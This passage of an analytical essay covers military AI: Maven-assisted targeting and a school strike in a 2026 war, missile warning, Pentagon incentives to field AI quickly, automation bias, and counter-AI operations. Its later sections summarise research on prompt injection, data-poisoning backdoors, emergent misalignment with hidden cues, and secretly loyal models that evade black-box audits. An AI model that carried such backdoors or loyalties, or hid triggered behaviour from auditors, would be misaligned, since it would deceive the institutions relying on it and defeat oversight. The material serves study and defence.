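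Horowitz points out that recognising a launch sooner could instead give a leader more time to think. If a warning crew needs four minutes to check an alarm and AI reduces this to one, the leader could have the other three minutes to decide. But the leader would lose that extra time if advisers expected an answer three minutes sooner, or if the crew had to check four times as many alarms.

In the US war against Iran in 2026, commanders used much of that time to strike more targets. They relied on the Maven Smart System, Palantir's software for combining intelligence and planning strikes. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that the Pentagon used it to identify priority targets and help choose the weapons. In one program, an officer can pick a target that AI has detected in a video feed, compare available aircraft or missiles by distance and time to strike, order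 the attack and watch the result. According to the Pentagon's chief AI officer, this used to take eight or nine systems, and people moved the information between them.

*What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that American forces used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war. CSIS puts this at ten times what was possible before. The average was one target every 86 seconds, although planners had prepared many of the targets before the war began. Breaking Defense's *'Insatiable appetite' for AI* reports that the head of the Pentagon's AI office later gave a total of 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about 340 a day.

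In exercises in 2023 and 2024, the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used about 20 people to match the performance of a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 during the invasion of Iraq. CSIS says that Maven can speed up decisions "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality", because people still validate the labels that AI puts on images. But the comparison between the two cells is based on how much work each could do, which is weak evidence of how often each would have chosen the wrong target.

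Israel reports a similar change in volume. Its forces used several AI systems in Gaza to propose targets, munitions and times for strikes. Arab News' *As AI enters warfare, who is responsible when machines get it wrong?* says that analysts reportedly went from about 50 targets a year to as many as 100 a day. It also quotes Admiral Brad Cooper, who led the American campaign against Iran, as saying that AI cut work of hours or days to seconds and that people would always make the final decisions. An officer who approves 100 targets a day can still reject any of them, but has less time to find a reason to do so.

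### The strike on Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, two American missiles hit a primary school in the Iranian town of Minab. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. The Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026) gives the most detailed account of the cause, citing unnamed officials involved in the Pentagon's unpublished investigation.

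The school stood on land that had once belonged to a military compound. Satellite images showed new walls and entrances by 2017, and later a football pitch and play markings. An American analyst noticed changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system that wasn't linked to the main targeting database. Before the war, the administration demanded an overwhelming attack, which left less time to check targets. The site went into Maven under its old classification and came out among the targets recommended for the first day. Staff used Maven to do much of the listing work in several minutes, when it had once taken hours.

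Some staff at Central Command, the headquarters for the campaign, expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir says it is not responsible for finding such problems and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. The Pentagon had cut its civilian-protection units by about 90 per cent, and the team at Central Command went from ten people to one. Nobody from those units reviewed the school site. The officials could not say whether a review by a full team would have caught the error.

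The case supports the concern about decision support, but it doesn't isolate the effect of AI. Commanders have bombed the wrong buildings on outdated intelligence before, and the political deadline and staff cuts would have caused trouble with any software. AI allowed fewer people to process a longer list of targets in less time, and some of them trusted it to run a check that it didn't run. After the strike, Palantir added a function that re-examines the intelligence behind each target, and it has already caught some anomalies, according to a person familiar with the work. The same technology can therefore support slower, more careful checking if commanders ask for it.

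Evidence from other operations does not settle whether AI makes targeting safer. In *Maven's dawn*, written for the monitoring group Airwars, Shabibi (2026) examined early use of Maven in Somalia and found no evidence that it reduced civilian harm. Harm rose after Maven was introduced, but that doesn't prove AI was the cause. The former deputy defence secretary Robert Work has argued that AI could save civilians by identifying targets better than people do. He cited an analysis of civilian casualties from American operations in Afghanistan, which attributed about half of those it examined to mistaken identification.

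### AI in warning systems

Armed forces have been slower to adopt AI for missile warning. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes American early-warning systems as semi-automated, meaning that computers help detect and track possible launches while people interpret the data and judge the threat. AI could improve both detection and checking. In 2024 the defence company Northrop Grumman was developing software for the US Space Force that uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to remove false missile tracks. Other proposals would compare the heat of a suspected launch with earlier ones, or look for patterns that point to a broken sensor. Faulty equipment has caused several nuclear false alarms, so these uses could make a mistaken war less likely.

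Agahi also warns that recognising a launch is easier than judging what it means. In 1983, the Soviet system reported five missiles because its satellites had mistaken sunlight on clouds for launches. A better detector might have avoided the error, but Petrov doubted the report because of what he knew about how a nuclear war would probably start. He thought that a real American first strike would involve hundreds or thousands of missiles.

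The Pentagon is looking for AI that would work across the assessment stage. According to Military Times' *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (2026), the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit wants software that combines satellite images, radar, live video and classified reports. It must show a result within five seconds of receiving the data, and preferably within two. Its alerts would carry a confidence score and suit three arrangements: an analyst takes part in each decision, a person supervises and can intervene, or other machines act automatically. The request describes what the Pentagon would like to buy, and it doesn't concern nuclear launch. But software that supports all three arrangements would let a commander remove people from the process later without building a new system.

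TechRadar's *America's Minuteman III missiles could reach 80 years* describes a more modest request from the air force, for an AI agent to bring together nuclear missile maintenance records from about 60 separate systems. Officials say launch decisions will stay with people. This fits Horowitz's expectation that states will be most careful where a mistake would do the most harm.

Even if states are cautious about launches, AI could help start a confrontation between nuclear powers in other ways. The Western Journal's *'More Dangerous Than Nuclear Weapons'* reports that an AI-assisted intelligence report in 2026 wrongly identified a Chinese ship as carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme, and that American forces nearly boarded it. An analyst had apparently used a general-purpose chatbot to help write the report. The outlet is partisan and its account is second-hand, so the details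 are uncertain. If the account is right, AI influenced a decision to confront a nuclear power even though no government had decided to delegate that judgement.

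## Why do defence organisations field and trust AI early?

Many officials usually share the decision about whether an AI system is useful enough to justify its mistakes. Each decides one part, such as whether to pay for a prototype, how long to test it or whether to use it in an exercise, and each has a budget and a career to protect. Together they can put a system into service before anyone knows how it will behave in a war. Soldiers don't necessarily believe a system's output once it is formally fielded, because trust is a habit that users develop. Staff may ignore software that their headquarters bought, or rely on a chatbot that nobody told them to use.

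### Interests inside a defence ministry

In *Essence of Decision* (1971), a study of the Cuban missile crisis, the political scientist Graham Allison made the classic case against treating a government as one rational player. He offered two other explanations of what governments do. The first is that large organisations follow their routines even where these don't fit. Soviet crews in Cuba laid out their missile sites in the pattern they used at home and at first did little to hide them, which helped American analysts recognise them from the air. The second is that policy can come out of bargaining between officials, whose views depend heavily on the posts they hold. An official who has to deliver a weapon will tend to see delay as the main danger, while one responsible for its safety will worry more about failure.

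In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), Scott Sagan, another political scientist, used organisation theory to study accidents and near-accidents in the American nuclear forces. He found that the forces often learned little from them, partly because an honest account would have embarrassed the people in charge. He also argued that armed forces protect their own budgets, independence and traditions, and that these interests may not match what the state needs. Many American naval officers were at first unenthusiastic about submarines that carry nuclear missiles, because these would take money from the ships they preferred. Those submarines became the part of the nuclear force most likely to survive a first strike.

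Organisational interests can slow the adoption of a technology as well as speed it up. An air force run by pilots has more reason to welcome AI that finds targets for pilots than AI that replaces them. Rivalry between services usually speeds adoption, because the service that fields a system first has a stronger claim to the mission and its funding. In the 1950s the US Army developed the Jupiter missile and the Air Force developed Thor, which had a similar range, because neither service wanted to leave the job to the other, and both missiles went into service.

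The people who build a weapon and the people who test it also face different rewards. Suppose that a year of extra testing would reveal any serious flaw in a system. If the delay does the armed force 10 units of harm and fielding a flawed system does 100, it should test when the chance of a flaw is above 10 per cent. The programme manager bears the full penalty for delay, but will probably change jobs within a few years and escape blame for flaws found later. If only a quarter of flaws come to light before then, the manager benefits from testing only when the chance of a flaw is above 40 per cent. Testers, by contrast, gain nothing if a good weapon arrives early and take the blame if they pass a bad one, so they have a reason to test however small the risk.

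More generally, the force should test when the chance of a flaw is above *D*/*C*, where *D* is the loss from delay and *C* is the loss from a fielded flaw. If a share *r* of flaws surface during the manager's time in the job, the manager will want to test only when the chance is above *D*/(*rC*). The testers are right to insist on testing if the chance is 20 per cent, but the manager is right to go ahead without it if the chance is 2 per cent. Weakening the test office gives the manager more say, which moves decisions towards the manager's threshold.

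Companies have their own reasons to want AI fielded early. Defence contractors have formed partnerships with leading AI companies to build military tools on the AI companies' most advanced models (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026, *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*). The Pentagon has also made awards directly to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, with a ceiling of $200 million, which Patell and Guest (2026) cite in *Demonstrating Restraint* as a sign of its interest. Abiri (2025) argues in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* that talk of a race with China persists because it suits companies that want less oversight and politicians who want a simple story. OpenAI, for instance, warned the US government in 2025 that the Chinese Communist Party was determined to overtake America by 2030. Such a warning may be right even if the company profits from it, so officials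 would need evidence about Chinese capabilities from people with no commercial interest in the matter.

### The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026

On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth sent senior leaders an AI strategy for the Department of War (2026), the administration's new name for the Department of Defense. He wrote that military AI would be a race for the foreseeable future and that "speed wins". He told them to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

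Hegseth did not define alignment. AI researchers would take it to mean that a system pursues the goals its users intend. In a paragraph about how quickly the department deploys software, it could also mean agreement between offices. If he meant the researchers' sense, he ranked speed above the central concern of the misalignment argument for every system, before anyone had examined a particular one. If he meant agreement between offices, he told officials not to wait for each other's consent, and the need for that consent is what normally lets a tester or a lawyer slow a project down.

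His orders on obstacles are clearer. He listed testing, evaluation and certification among the "blockers" to eliminate, along with problems in data sharing, contracting and hiring. A "Barrier Removal Board" would meet monthly, with authority to waive any requirement that isn't in statute. Officials were to weigh risks "as if we were at war". He also wanted the forces to have the newest commercial models within 30 days of public release, and made this a primary criterion for buying them. With such frequent updates, any estimate of a system's error rate rests on a shorter record of use, in which fewer of its mistakes will have appeared.

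Hegseth also tied money to adoption. His AI office would measure how much people used each system and how it affected their missions, and later funding would depend mainly on those measures. Exercises that did not make meaningful use of AI would face a budget review. Seven flagship projects would each have a single accountable leader, monthly progress reports and a first demonstration within six months. One of them, Agent Network, is to develop AI agents for managing battles, from planning a campaign to carrying out strikes.

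A commander who doubts a tool now has a financial reason to use it anyway. Measures of mission impact might reveal a system's errors, but the unclassified strategy includes no separate measure of how often a system is wrong. This is close to Christiano's worry about organisations that pursue whatever they can measure. Hegseth defends the approach by arguing that small teams learn fastest when they give software to its users and correct it within days. That should work well for faults that appear in daily use, but much less well for faults that would appear only in a major war, which no exercise fully reproduces.

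### Cuts to the Pentagon's operational test office

Congress created the Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983, after scandals over weapons that had failed in tests or in combat. The office approves test plans for the largest programmes and reports on whether the weapons work in realistic conditions. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered its staff cut from 94 to 46 and ended its contractor support. He said a review had found redundant functions and that the cuts would save more than $300 million a year.

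Unnamed sources gave a different explanation in Military Times' *Behemoth Golden Dome may face lackluster scrutiny in Trump’s Pentagon* (2025). They described long-standing tension between the office and the armed services, made worse by pressure to announce quick successes. The final provocation, they said, was the office's plan to oversee testing of Golden Dome, President Donald Trump's missile defence project. Officials feared this would delay the project and raise its cost, and one source said the office had been told the programme "needed to be successful for Mr. Trump". The account closely fits the theory of bureaucratic politics, but its sources are anonymous and may have had a stake in the dispute.

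The effects of the cuts are better documented than the motive. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, interviewed the staff who assess individual weapons. Its *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) reports that the cuts had left them with more programmes, programmes outside their expertise, or both. The end of one support contract also disrupted their access to test data for about two months. Authorised civilian posts fell from 126 to 30, although staffing had recovered to 45 by September 2025, according to Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). The office also lost most of its senior civilians. GAO found that these officials had put it "on more equal standing" with the military leaders of weapons programmes, a finding quoted in a letter of protest to Hegseth from the Office of Senator Elizabeth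 Warren (2026).

The office oversaw 265 programmes in the 2024 fiscal year and 173 in the next. Some left the list for ordinary reasons, such as completed tests or cancellation. In February 2026 the office was overseeing only 15 of about 110 programmes on a fast-track route for new weapons, and its staff feared that the services could use this route to avoid legally required tests. Hegseth defended the general trade-off in November 2025, saying, "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." Troops who wait years for a perfect weapon may have to fight with a worse one in the meantime. GAO has warned of a greater risk of unnoticed faults but has not identified a fielded weapon with a fault that the office would have caught. Its figures cover all weapons, not only those that use AI.

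A smaller office, the Pentagon's Responsible AI Division, deals specifically with AI. Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026) reports that the division had filled three of its ten posts in February 2026. By April, 29 of the 64 tasks in the department's plan for responsible AI remained unfinished. A council that coordinates this work did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025 because the division was busy with other things, including guidance on generative AI. This could happen without anyone opposing safety, because the same few people had to help the department adopt AI and check that it did so carefully.

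### From fielding to trust

Once a system is in service, its users have to decide how far to trust its advice. The opposite of automation bias is algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a machine's advice when it deserves to be followed. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, studied who is prone to each. They surveyed 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Respondents had to identify aircraft with advice from either a person or an AI system. The researchers varied how competent the adviser was said to be and looked at how far the advice changed respondents' answers.

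People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice, while those with a little experience relied on it too much. This over-reliance levelled off among those who knew most. Horowitz and Kahn compare the pattern to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overrate their understanding of it. The difficulty of the task, general trust in AI and the way the adviser's competence was described also affected the results. A label such as "fully tested" can therefore increase trust, whether or not the testing was thorough.

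The sample was the general public, and nobody's life depended on the answers. Horowitz and Kahn reply that junior personnel identify aircraft in real operations, and that there is no reason to expect them to differ from other people at this. If they are right, a sudden expansion of AI use is risky. Hegseth's strategy promises leading AI models to three million military and civilian personnel, and many of them would go through a stage of trusting AI too much. Training and longer use could bring them out of it.

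The US Army's Patriot missile batteries show how an organisation can teach its people to trust a machine. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriots shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy Hornet, killing the three men aboard. Patriot can identify a target from its speed, position, electronic emissions and reply to a friend-or-foe signal. In automatic mode it can fire unless someone stops it. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, trace the crews' trust to several ordinary causes. Army guidance made automatic mode the default because crews have little time to stop a ballistic missile. Training relied on rote drills, and Patriot had a good reputation from the 1991 Gulf War, although analysts later disputed how many missiles it had hit.

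In some of the friendly-fire incidents of 2003, the battery wasn't in automatic mode. It recommended a target it had misidentified, and a person confirmed the shot. The crew had the authority to refuse, but they had been instructed and trained to react quickly and trust the system.

A system can also be very accurate overall and still raise many false alarms relative to real ones. Suppose that 40,000 friendly flights and ten enemy missiles come within range of a set of batteries. The computers recognise every missile and mistake only one friendly aircraft in 10,000 for a missile. They will raise 14 alarms, and four of them, or 29 per cent, will be for friendly aircraft. A crew that knows only that the system correctly identifies 99.99 per cent of aircraft will trust its alarms far too much.

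The US Navy taught its crews to trust the machine less. Its Aegis system has much the same automatic functions as Patriot, but several sailors take part in identifying an aircraft, and crews learn from training manuals that the equipment may be wrong. This did not prevent the *Vincennes* disaster, in which the crew misread correct information from their computers. Kahn and colleagues conclude that neither trusting nor doubting the machine is safe in itself. More suspicion would have helped the Patriot crews but made the *Vincennes* crew's mistake worse.

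### Reasons for caution, in America and China

Armed forces have often been slow to adopt AI. In 2024 the DoD Inspector General found that key policy documents were still in draft, which left the responsibilities of the Pentagon's AI office unclear and might have kept the department from getting the full benefit of the technology. Annett and Giordano report in *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* that Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, has said the department historically used too little AI. Hegseth's strategy is also evidence of this reluctance, since the department wouldn't have needed a board to remove its own barriers if it had already been eager to field AI.

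Commanders have good reasons to be cautious about AI. They plan around weapons that behave the same way each time, and they answer for the results when a weapon does not. A Pentagon directive on autonomous weapons, first issued in 2012 and revised in 2023, also requires senior officials to review certain weapons before development and again before fielding. These reviews can stop a bad system, but the directive applies to weapons, so it doesn't cover most software that only recommends targets. It is also departmental policy, not law, so a defence secretary can change it without asking Congress. Congress has tried to protect the test office through its defence act for 2026, which requires the secretary to request enough money for the office to do its job.

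Chinese experts have expressed similar doubts about their own forces. For *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024), Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology reviewed dozens of Chinese-language journal articles by defence specialists. The specialists worried about poor data, inadequate sensors and communications, weak testing and networks that an enemy could attack. They also questioned whether commanders could trust systems whose reasoning they didn't understand. These writers have interests too, since a specialist who describes a gap may want money to fill it. AI has also improved considerably since they wrote.

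Distrust of people can have the opposite effect. Chinese military publications have complained for years that some officers can't judge a situation, make operational decisions or handle surprises, and leaders who believe this may see AI as a remedy. The evidence doesn't show which concern will prevail, but it weakens the assumption that China will field whatever it can build. Much of the American case for haste depends on that assumption.

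### How a flawed system can gain power without deceiving anyone

Carlsmith treats the people who decide on deployment as a single actor, and explains the release of dangerous systems by motives such as profit and fear of rivals. Inside a defence ministry, a system can also gain authority through a series of decisions that each make sense to the person making them. The supplier delivers its newest model on time. A project leader needs something to show at the monthly review, and the board waives a test that would cause a delay. The remaining testers are too busy with other programmes to object. A commander uses the system because funding depends on use, and an operator with a few weeks' experience comes to rely on its answers. A misaligned system would not have to hide its goals from any of these people, because none of them has had both the time and a reason to look for those goals.

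A fully staffed test office would catch more faults but could not rule out misalignment. Fujimoto and Benz compare the problem with nuclear arms control, in which inspectors could measure the neutrons from a Soviet missile's warheads to tell whether it was a banned type or a permitted one that looked the same. No method of examining the inside of an AI system yet provides evidence that experts would generally accept as conclusive. Testers can still observe how a system behaves, but this is useful only if the test resembles the situation in which the system would misbehave.

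People trust a machine less after they have seen it fail, even if it is usually reliable, so they tend to stop using systems with obvious faults. The systems that stay in service will include good ones and ones whose faults appear only in rare conditions, and users may trust both equally. By the time such a fault appears, other parts of the force may depend on the system, which makes it harder to remove.

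These pressures make people more likely to deploy a system they should not, which is one step in the misalignment argument, but they don't make the system more likely to seek power. Patriot's errors killed three people in 2003, but Patriot had no aims of its own, and the Army was free to change how its crews used it.

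## How can an adversary make an AI system fail?

In 2003, Patriot batteries shot down friendly aircraft without Iraqi interference. An enemy that understood such a system well enough might cause the same mistake on purpose. A counter-AI operation is an adversary's attempt to deceive, corrupt, steal or disable an AI system. It can make a well-designed system misbehave, and in some cases it could give a system a goal that its developers never chose.

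### Kinds of counter-AI operation

Some attacks change only the system's input. Researchers showed as early as 2014 that someone who controls an AI system's input can manipulate its output, according to *SABER*, a programme page from DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. A pattern printed on a vehicle might lead a camera system to classify it as something else. Unlike ordinary camouflage, the pattern would not hide the vehicle from people, because it exploits a quirk in what one system has learned.

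Language models are also vulnerable to hidden instructions. They receive both their instructions and the material they work on as text, so a model may follow a command planted in a document it was only supposed to summarise. If an intelligence staff uses a model to sort captured papers, the enemy can write papers that contain instructions for the model.

An adversary can also corrupt a system's training data, which is called data poisoning. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) distinguishes sabotage, which makes a model worse at its work, from subversion, which makes it work for the attacker. Sabotage is easier to notice because developers routinely measure their models' capabilities. Anyone can put poisoned text on the public web, but a developer's filters may remove it. The data for later stages of training is mostly private, so an attacker usually needs an insider to poison it. The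 insider can study the filters and design examples that pass them.

Poisoning has already happened outside the laboratory. In 2025 a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator placed text in public code repositories that the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train its R1 model. He acted alone, without a state's money or spies. Banerjee and Aarne report that the text let users get around the model's safety rules.

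Other attacks target a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training. Crude damage is easy to detect because the model performs much worse than earlier copies that developers saved. Banerjee and Aarne worry more about an attacker who replaces the whole file with a poisoned model trained elsewhere. Developers can guard against this by recording a digital fingerprint of the file and checking it at each stage. Stealing the weights does no immediate harm to the system, but it gives the thief a copy to study in private.

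Finally, an adversary can attack the data and networks a model needs, rather than the model itself, by jamming a radio link or altering a database. In the Minab strike, an outdated record of a military site ended up among the recommended targets. An enemy with access to such a database could deliberately add false records.

### How many poisoned documents does it take?

Researchers used to assume that poisoning a model required controlling a fixed share of its training data, such as 0.1 per cent. This was reassuring because larger models learn from more text, so attackers would need more poisoned text. Souly, Rando and colleagues, mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, tested the assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025).

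Researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (weights), and gave the larger ones proportionally more text. They added poisoned documents to the training text to create a backdoor, which is a hidden response to a trigger. A model with the backdoor produced gibberish whenever it met a certain phrase and behaved normally otherwise. A hundred poisoned documents were not enough, but 250 worked at every model size. Those 250 made up 0.00016 per cent of the largest model's training text. If the attack had required 0.1 per cent, the attacker would have had to plant about 155,000 documents of the same length.

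The number of poisoned examples also mattered most in fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on a smaller dataset. When Souly and colleagues raised the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000, the attack worked about as well.

These experiments have limits. Gibberish is a simple behaviour, and harmful actions that depend on context may need more poisoned data. Leading models are also much larger than the largest one tested, which had 13 billion parameters. Souly and colleagues did not test whether their backdoors would survive realistic safety training. When they continued training on clean text, a different backdoor, which switched the model from English to German, slowly weakened. The results undermine the argument that the volume of training data protects large models, but they do not demonstrate a complete attack on a working product.

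Later research suggests that filtering is a less dependable defence. Banerjee and Aarne describe an attack called Phantom Transfer, whose poisoned examples an AI judge failed to remove even though researchers had told it how the attack worked and what behaviour to expect. Another method, inductive backdoors, relies on the model generalising from its training data to both the trigger and the harmful behaviour, so neither has to appear in that data.

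### Emergent misalignment

A narrow change to a model can also have much wider effects than anyone planned. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on examples of insecure code written without warning the user. The model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. They called this emergent misalignment. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) is a follow-up to that work.

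The effect is real but less common than the first reports suggested. The original team found misaligned answers 20 per cent of the time on eight questions they chose as interesting, but only 6 per cent of the time on 48 questions fixed in advance. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, reproduced the effect in GPT-4o, but only two of 12 open models showed it consistently, both with more than 200 billion parameters. It appeared late in training, and in five of the seven affected runs, stopping early avoided it and kept at least 90 per cent of the skill being taught.

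*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) shows how easily such experiments can mislead. A difference in the length of the answers in the training data explained much of why a few good examples seemed to realign a misaligned model almost at once. Once the researchers evened out the lengths, they could repeatedly make the models misaligned and then aligned again.

Dubiński and colleagues found a more serious problem with apparent cures. When they mixed the insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations in training, the models looked safe in standard tests. They then asked the same questions but told the models to format their answers as code, a format that resembled the harmful part of the training.

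| Model | Share of insecure code in fine-tuning | Misaligned answers, standard test | Misaligned answers, code-like format |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 20% | under 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o | 90% | under 0.4% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 20% | under 2.1% | 31.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 90% | under 2.1% | 43.3% |

The cue can be non-technical. In another test, a fifth of the training examples were fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were harmless recipes without fish. The model gave no misaligned answers when a user was bored on a road trip, but gave them 8.7 per cent of the time when the user was bored on a fishing trip. A model fine-tuned on the insecure code also still had the problem after further fine-tuning on 10,000 good examples. Carlsmith described this danger, in which a repair hides a fault instead of fixing it.

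Stopping training early may have the same weakness. Schreiber and Goldstein tried hostile prompts on two models whose training they had stopped early. One resisted them about as well as a model trained on secure code, but the other behaved much like the fully trained, misaligned version.

None of these experiments required an adversary. Schreiber and Goldstein imagine a defence ministry that fine-tunes a model to refuse fewer requests and accidentally gets one that deceives its users. If the harmful behaviour depends on a cue that is rare in peacetime, the ministry's tests could miss it, and an adversary that learned the cue could use it to trigger the behaviour.

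### Secret loyalties

In the usual misalignment argument, a system acquires a wrong goal by accident during training. Someone can also deliberately give a system a secret loyalty, so that it covertly serves a particular person, group or state while appearing to work normally for everyone else. Such a system is misaligned with the institution that uses it, but it does what the person who corrupted it wanted.

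Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) lists officials and foreign adversaries among those who might install a secret loyalty in an AI system, but identifies the leaders of AI projects as the greatest risk. A chief executive whose staff is mostly obedient AI systems could order them to make the next generation secretly loyal. That generation could pass the loyalty on to its successors, until some of them controlled military equipment. Banerjee and Aarne point out that a misaligned AI system could do something similar without a human conspirator, if its developer used it to help build the next model.

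Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, built a limited version to see whether auditors could find it. They fine-tuned three small models to favour one politician. When a user held extreme views that would benefit this politician, the models encouraged the user to act on them. Otherwise they behaved like normal assistants. The hidden behaviour appeared in about 70 per cent of the conversations designed to trigger it, no more than 2.5 per cent of those where the user's views didn't fit, and no more than 1 per cent of those about a different politician.

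The auditors could feed text to the models and read the replies but couldn't look inside the models. None of five standard techniques found the loyalty unless the auditor already knew which politician it served. Even then, the best technique succeeded only 17 per cent of the time. Knowing what kind of conversation would trigger the loyalty did not help without the politician's name.

An auditor could try every combination of beneficiary and situation, but the number of conversations needed grows quickly. With 50 possible beneficiaries, 200 possible situations and 20 conversations for each pair, checking one model would take 200,000.

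Inspecting the training data worked better. Lamerton and Roger asked another AI model to rate samples of the data for signs of trouble. When one example in eight was poisoned, five of the seven samples with the highest rating were poisoned. When one in 32 was poisoned, one of the three samples with the highest rating was, which would still be enough to start an investigation. But a ministry that buys a commercial model may never see its training data, and methods like Phantom Transfer might get past the rating model. Examining a model's internal workings could also help, but Lamerton and Roger did not try it.

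A secret loyalty seems much harder to install than a simple backdoor. In the same experiments, a model learned to give a fixed reply to a fixed phrase from fewer than 1,000 examples, whereas the loyalty took about 60,000. The finding about 250 documents therefore doesn't mean that a stranger on the internet could give a model a complicated hidden goal. An insider who controls the fine-tuning data is a more likely source. These models also had no plans of their own. In mid-2026 Banerjee and Aarne judged that existing models could not yet scheme on an attacker's behalf across many situations, but might be able to soon.

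### Reliability in tests and in war

Testers usually estimate reliability by trying a system in a range of situations and counting its failures. That estimate is too optimistic when there is an adversary, because the adversary looks for situations where the system fails and tries to create them.

Suppose a system fails in one of every 1,000 situations. A tester who tries 500 at random has a 61 per cent chance of seeing no failures. An opponent with a stolen copy could try 5,000 and would have a better than 99 per cent chance of finding at least one failure. If the opponent can recreate that situation on the battlefield, it can make the system fail whenever it wants.

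An opponent who finds a good attack also has a reason to save it for a crisis, because using it reveals the weakness and lets the owner repair it. Years of good performance could therefore mean that nobody has found a weakness, or that somebody has found one and kept quiet. The failure may also be widespread, because every copy of a model has the same weakness, whereas a trick that fools one officer may not fool the next.

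The Federation of American Scientists treats risk as the product of threat, vulnerability and consequence. An intelligent enemy makes these factors depend on one another, because it will attack where the system is weakest and when a failure would do the most damage. Estimating each factor separately in peacetime will therefore tend to understate the risk.

A small chance of such an attack can change the decision to delegate. In the earlier example, an AI system chose wrongly 3 per cent of the time, and delegation was worthwhile if people would be too late more than 22 per cent of the time. If there is also a 5 per cent chance that the enemy can make the system choose wrongly every time, its expected error rate rises to almost 8 per cent, and delegation is worthwhile only if people would be too late more than 76 per cent of the time. If the chance of such an attack is above about 7 per cent,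 delegation is never worthwhile.

Nobody has good figures on how well these attacks work against real weapons. DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) explains that most demonstrations take place in laboratories, where researchers control the data and can see how the AI works. An attack that works there may fail amid dust, movement and bad light. But an enemy could combine several methods, and researchers have hardly explored such combinations. DARPA concludes that the security risks of AI on the battlefield "remain largely unknown".

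Its SABER programme is meant to reduce this ignorance. Over 24 months, specialists will attack the American military's AI systems in realistic exercises, concentrating on autonomous ground vehicles and aircraft that could enter service within one to three years. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026) reports a $3.9 million contract for the defence company BAE Systems. The software company Kitware has another for about $4 million and leads the work on attacks in the physical world. Such exercises should give better estimates than random testing, although a real enemy may find weaknesses the specialists missed.

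### Early use or lower confidence

Fear of counter-AI operations could make a government hastier or more cautious, depending largely on when it thinks the enemy will find a weakness. Suppose a planned attack relies on an AI system that locates mobile missile launchers. The attack has an 80 per cent chance of success if the system works and a 20 per cent chance if the enemy can deceive it.

If the government believes its system is sound today but has a 50 per cent chance of being compromised within a month, it will expect the attack's chance of success to fall from 80 to 50 per cent. A government that expects war anyway then has a reason to strike now. But if it thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that the enemy can *already* deceive the system, its chance of success is 50 per cent today and will be no better next month. It then gains nothing by hurrying, and the attack looks less attractive.

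The side that holds the counter-AI weapon can feel pressure to use it early too, because an update to the rival's model might remove the weakness it exploits. Hegseth's plan to field new commercial models within 30 days of release would shorten how long many such attacks work, which is good for security. In a crisis, however, the plan could also encourage a rival to use them before the next update.

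Early use is almost always destabilising, because it rewards the side that moves first. Lower confidence in a system is stabilising if a government would need that system for a surprise attack. Doubt about a system that warns of an attack or helps a state retaliate is destabilising, because it makes the government more like the exposed one in the earlier first-strike example, which attacks at a lower level of risk. A system that tracks enemy missiles may serve both purposes, so doubt about it could make its owner both less willing to start a war and more afraid of being attacked.

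The owner must also suspect a weakness before it becomes less confident in its system. An opponent could try to deter an attack by announcing that it can defeat the system, but proving this would help the owner repair the weakness. Fearon's weak state has the same problem with its secret defence. The owner might therefore go to war with full confidence in a system that its enemy can already defeat. General evidence that such systems are vulnerable, which SABER might produce, could make governments more careful without revealing any particular method of attack.

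### Attacks that go wrong

An adversary might hold back from such an attack because it can't predict the result. Instead of just stopping, a deceived or corrupted weapon could fire at the wrong target, including the attacker's own people, or cause an incident that its owner mistakes for the start of a war. The owner might not be able to tell sabotage from a malfunction. These dangers are also relevant to proposals to deter a rival's AI projects by threatening to sabotage them.

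The experiments give the objection some support. Banerjee and Aarne call the poisoning of public data a "spray and pray" operation, and a state that poisons the web may also poison the models its own companies train on it. The simple backdoor that Lamerton and Roger built activated in up to 21 per cent of ordinary conversations at one stage of training, although this later fell to 1 per cent. When they left out examples of when *not* to show the loyalty, it spread to politicians who resembled the intended one. Emergent misalignment is even harder to steer, since researchers discovered it without trying to produce it.

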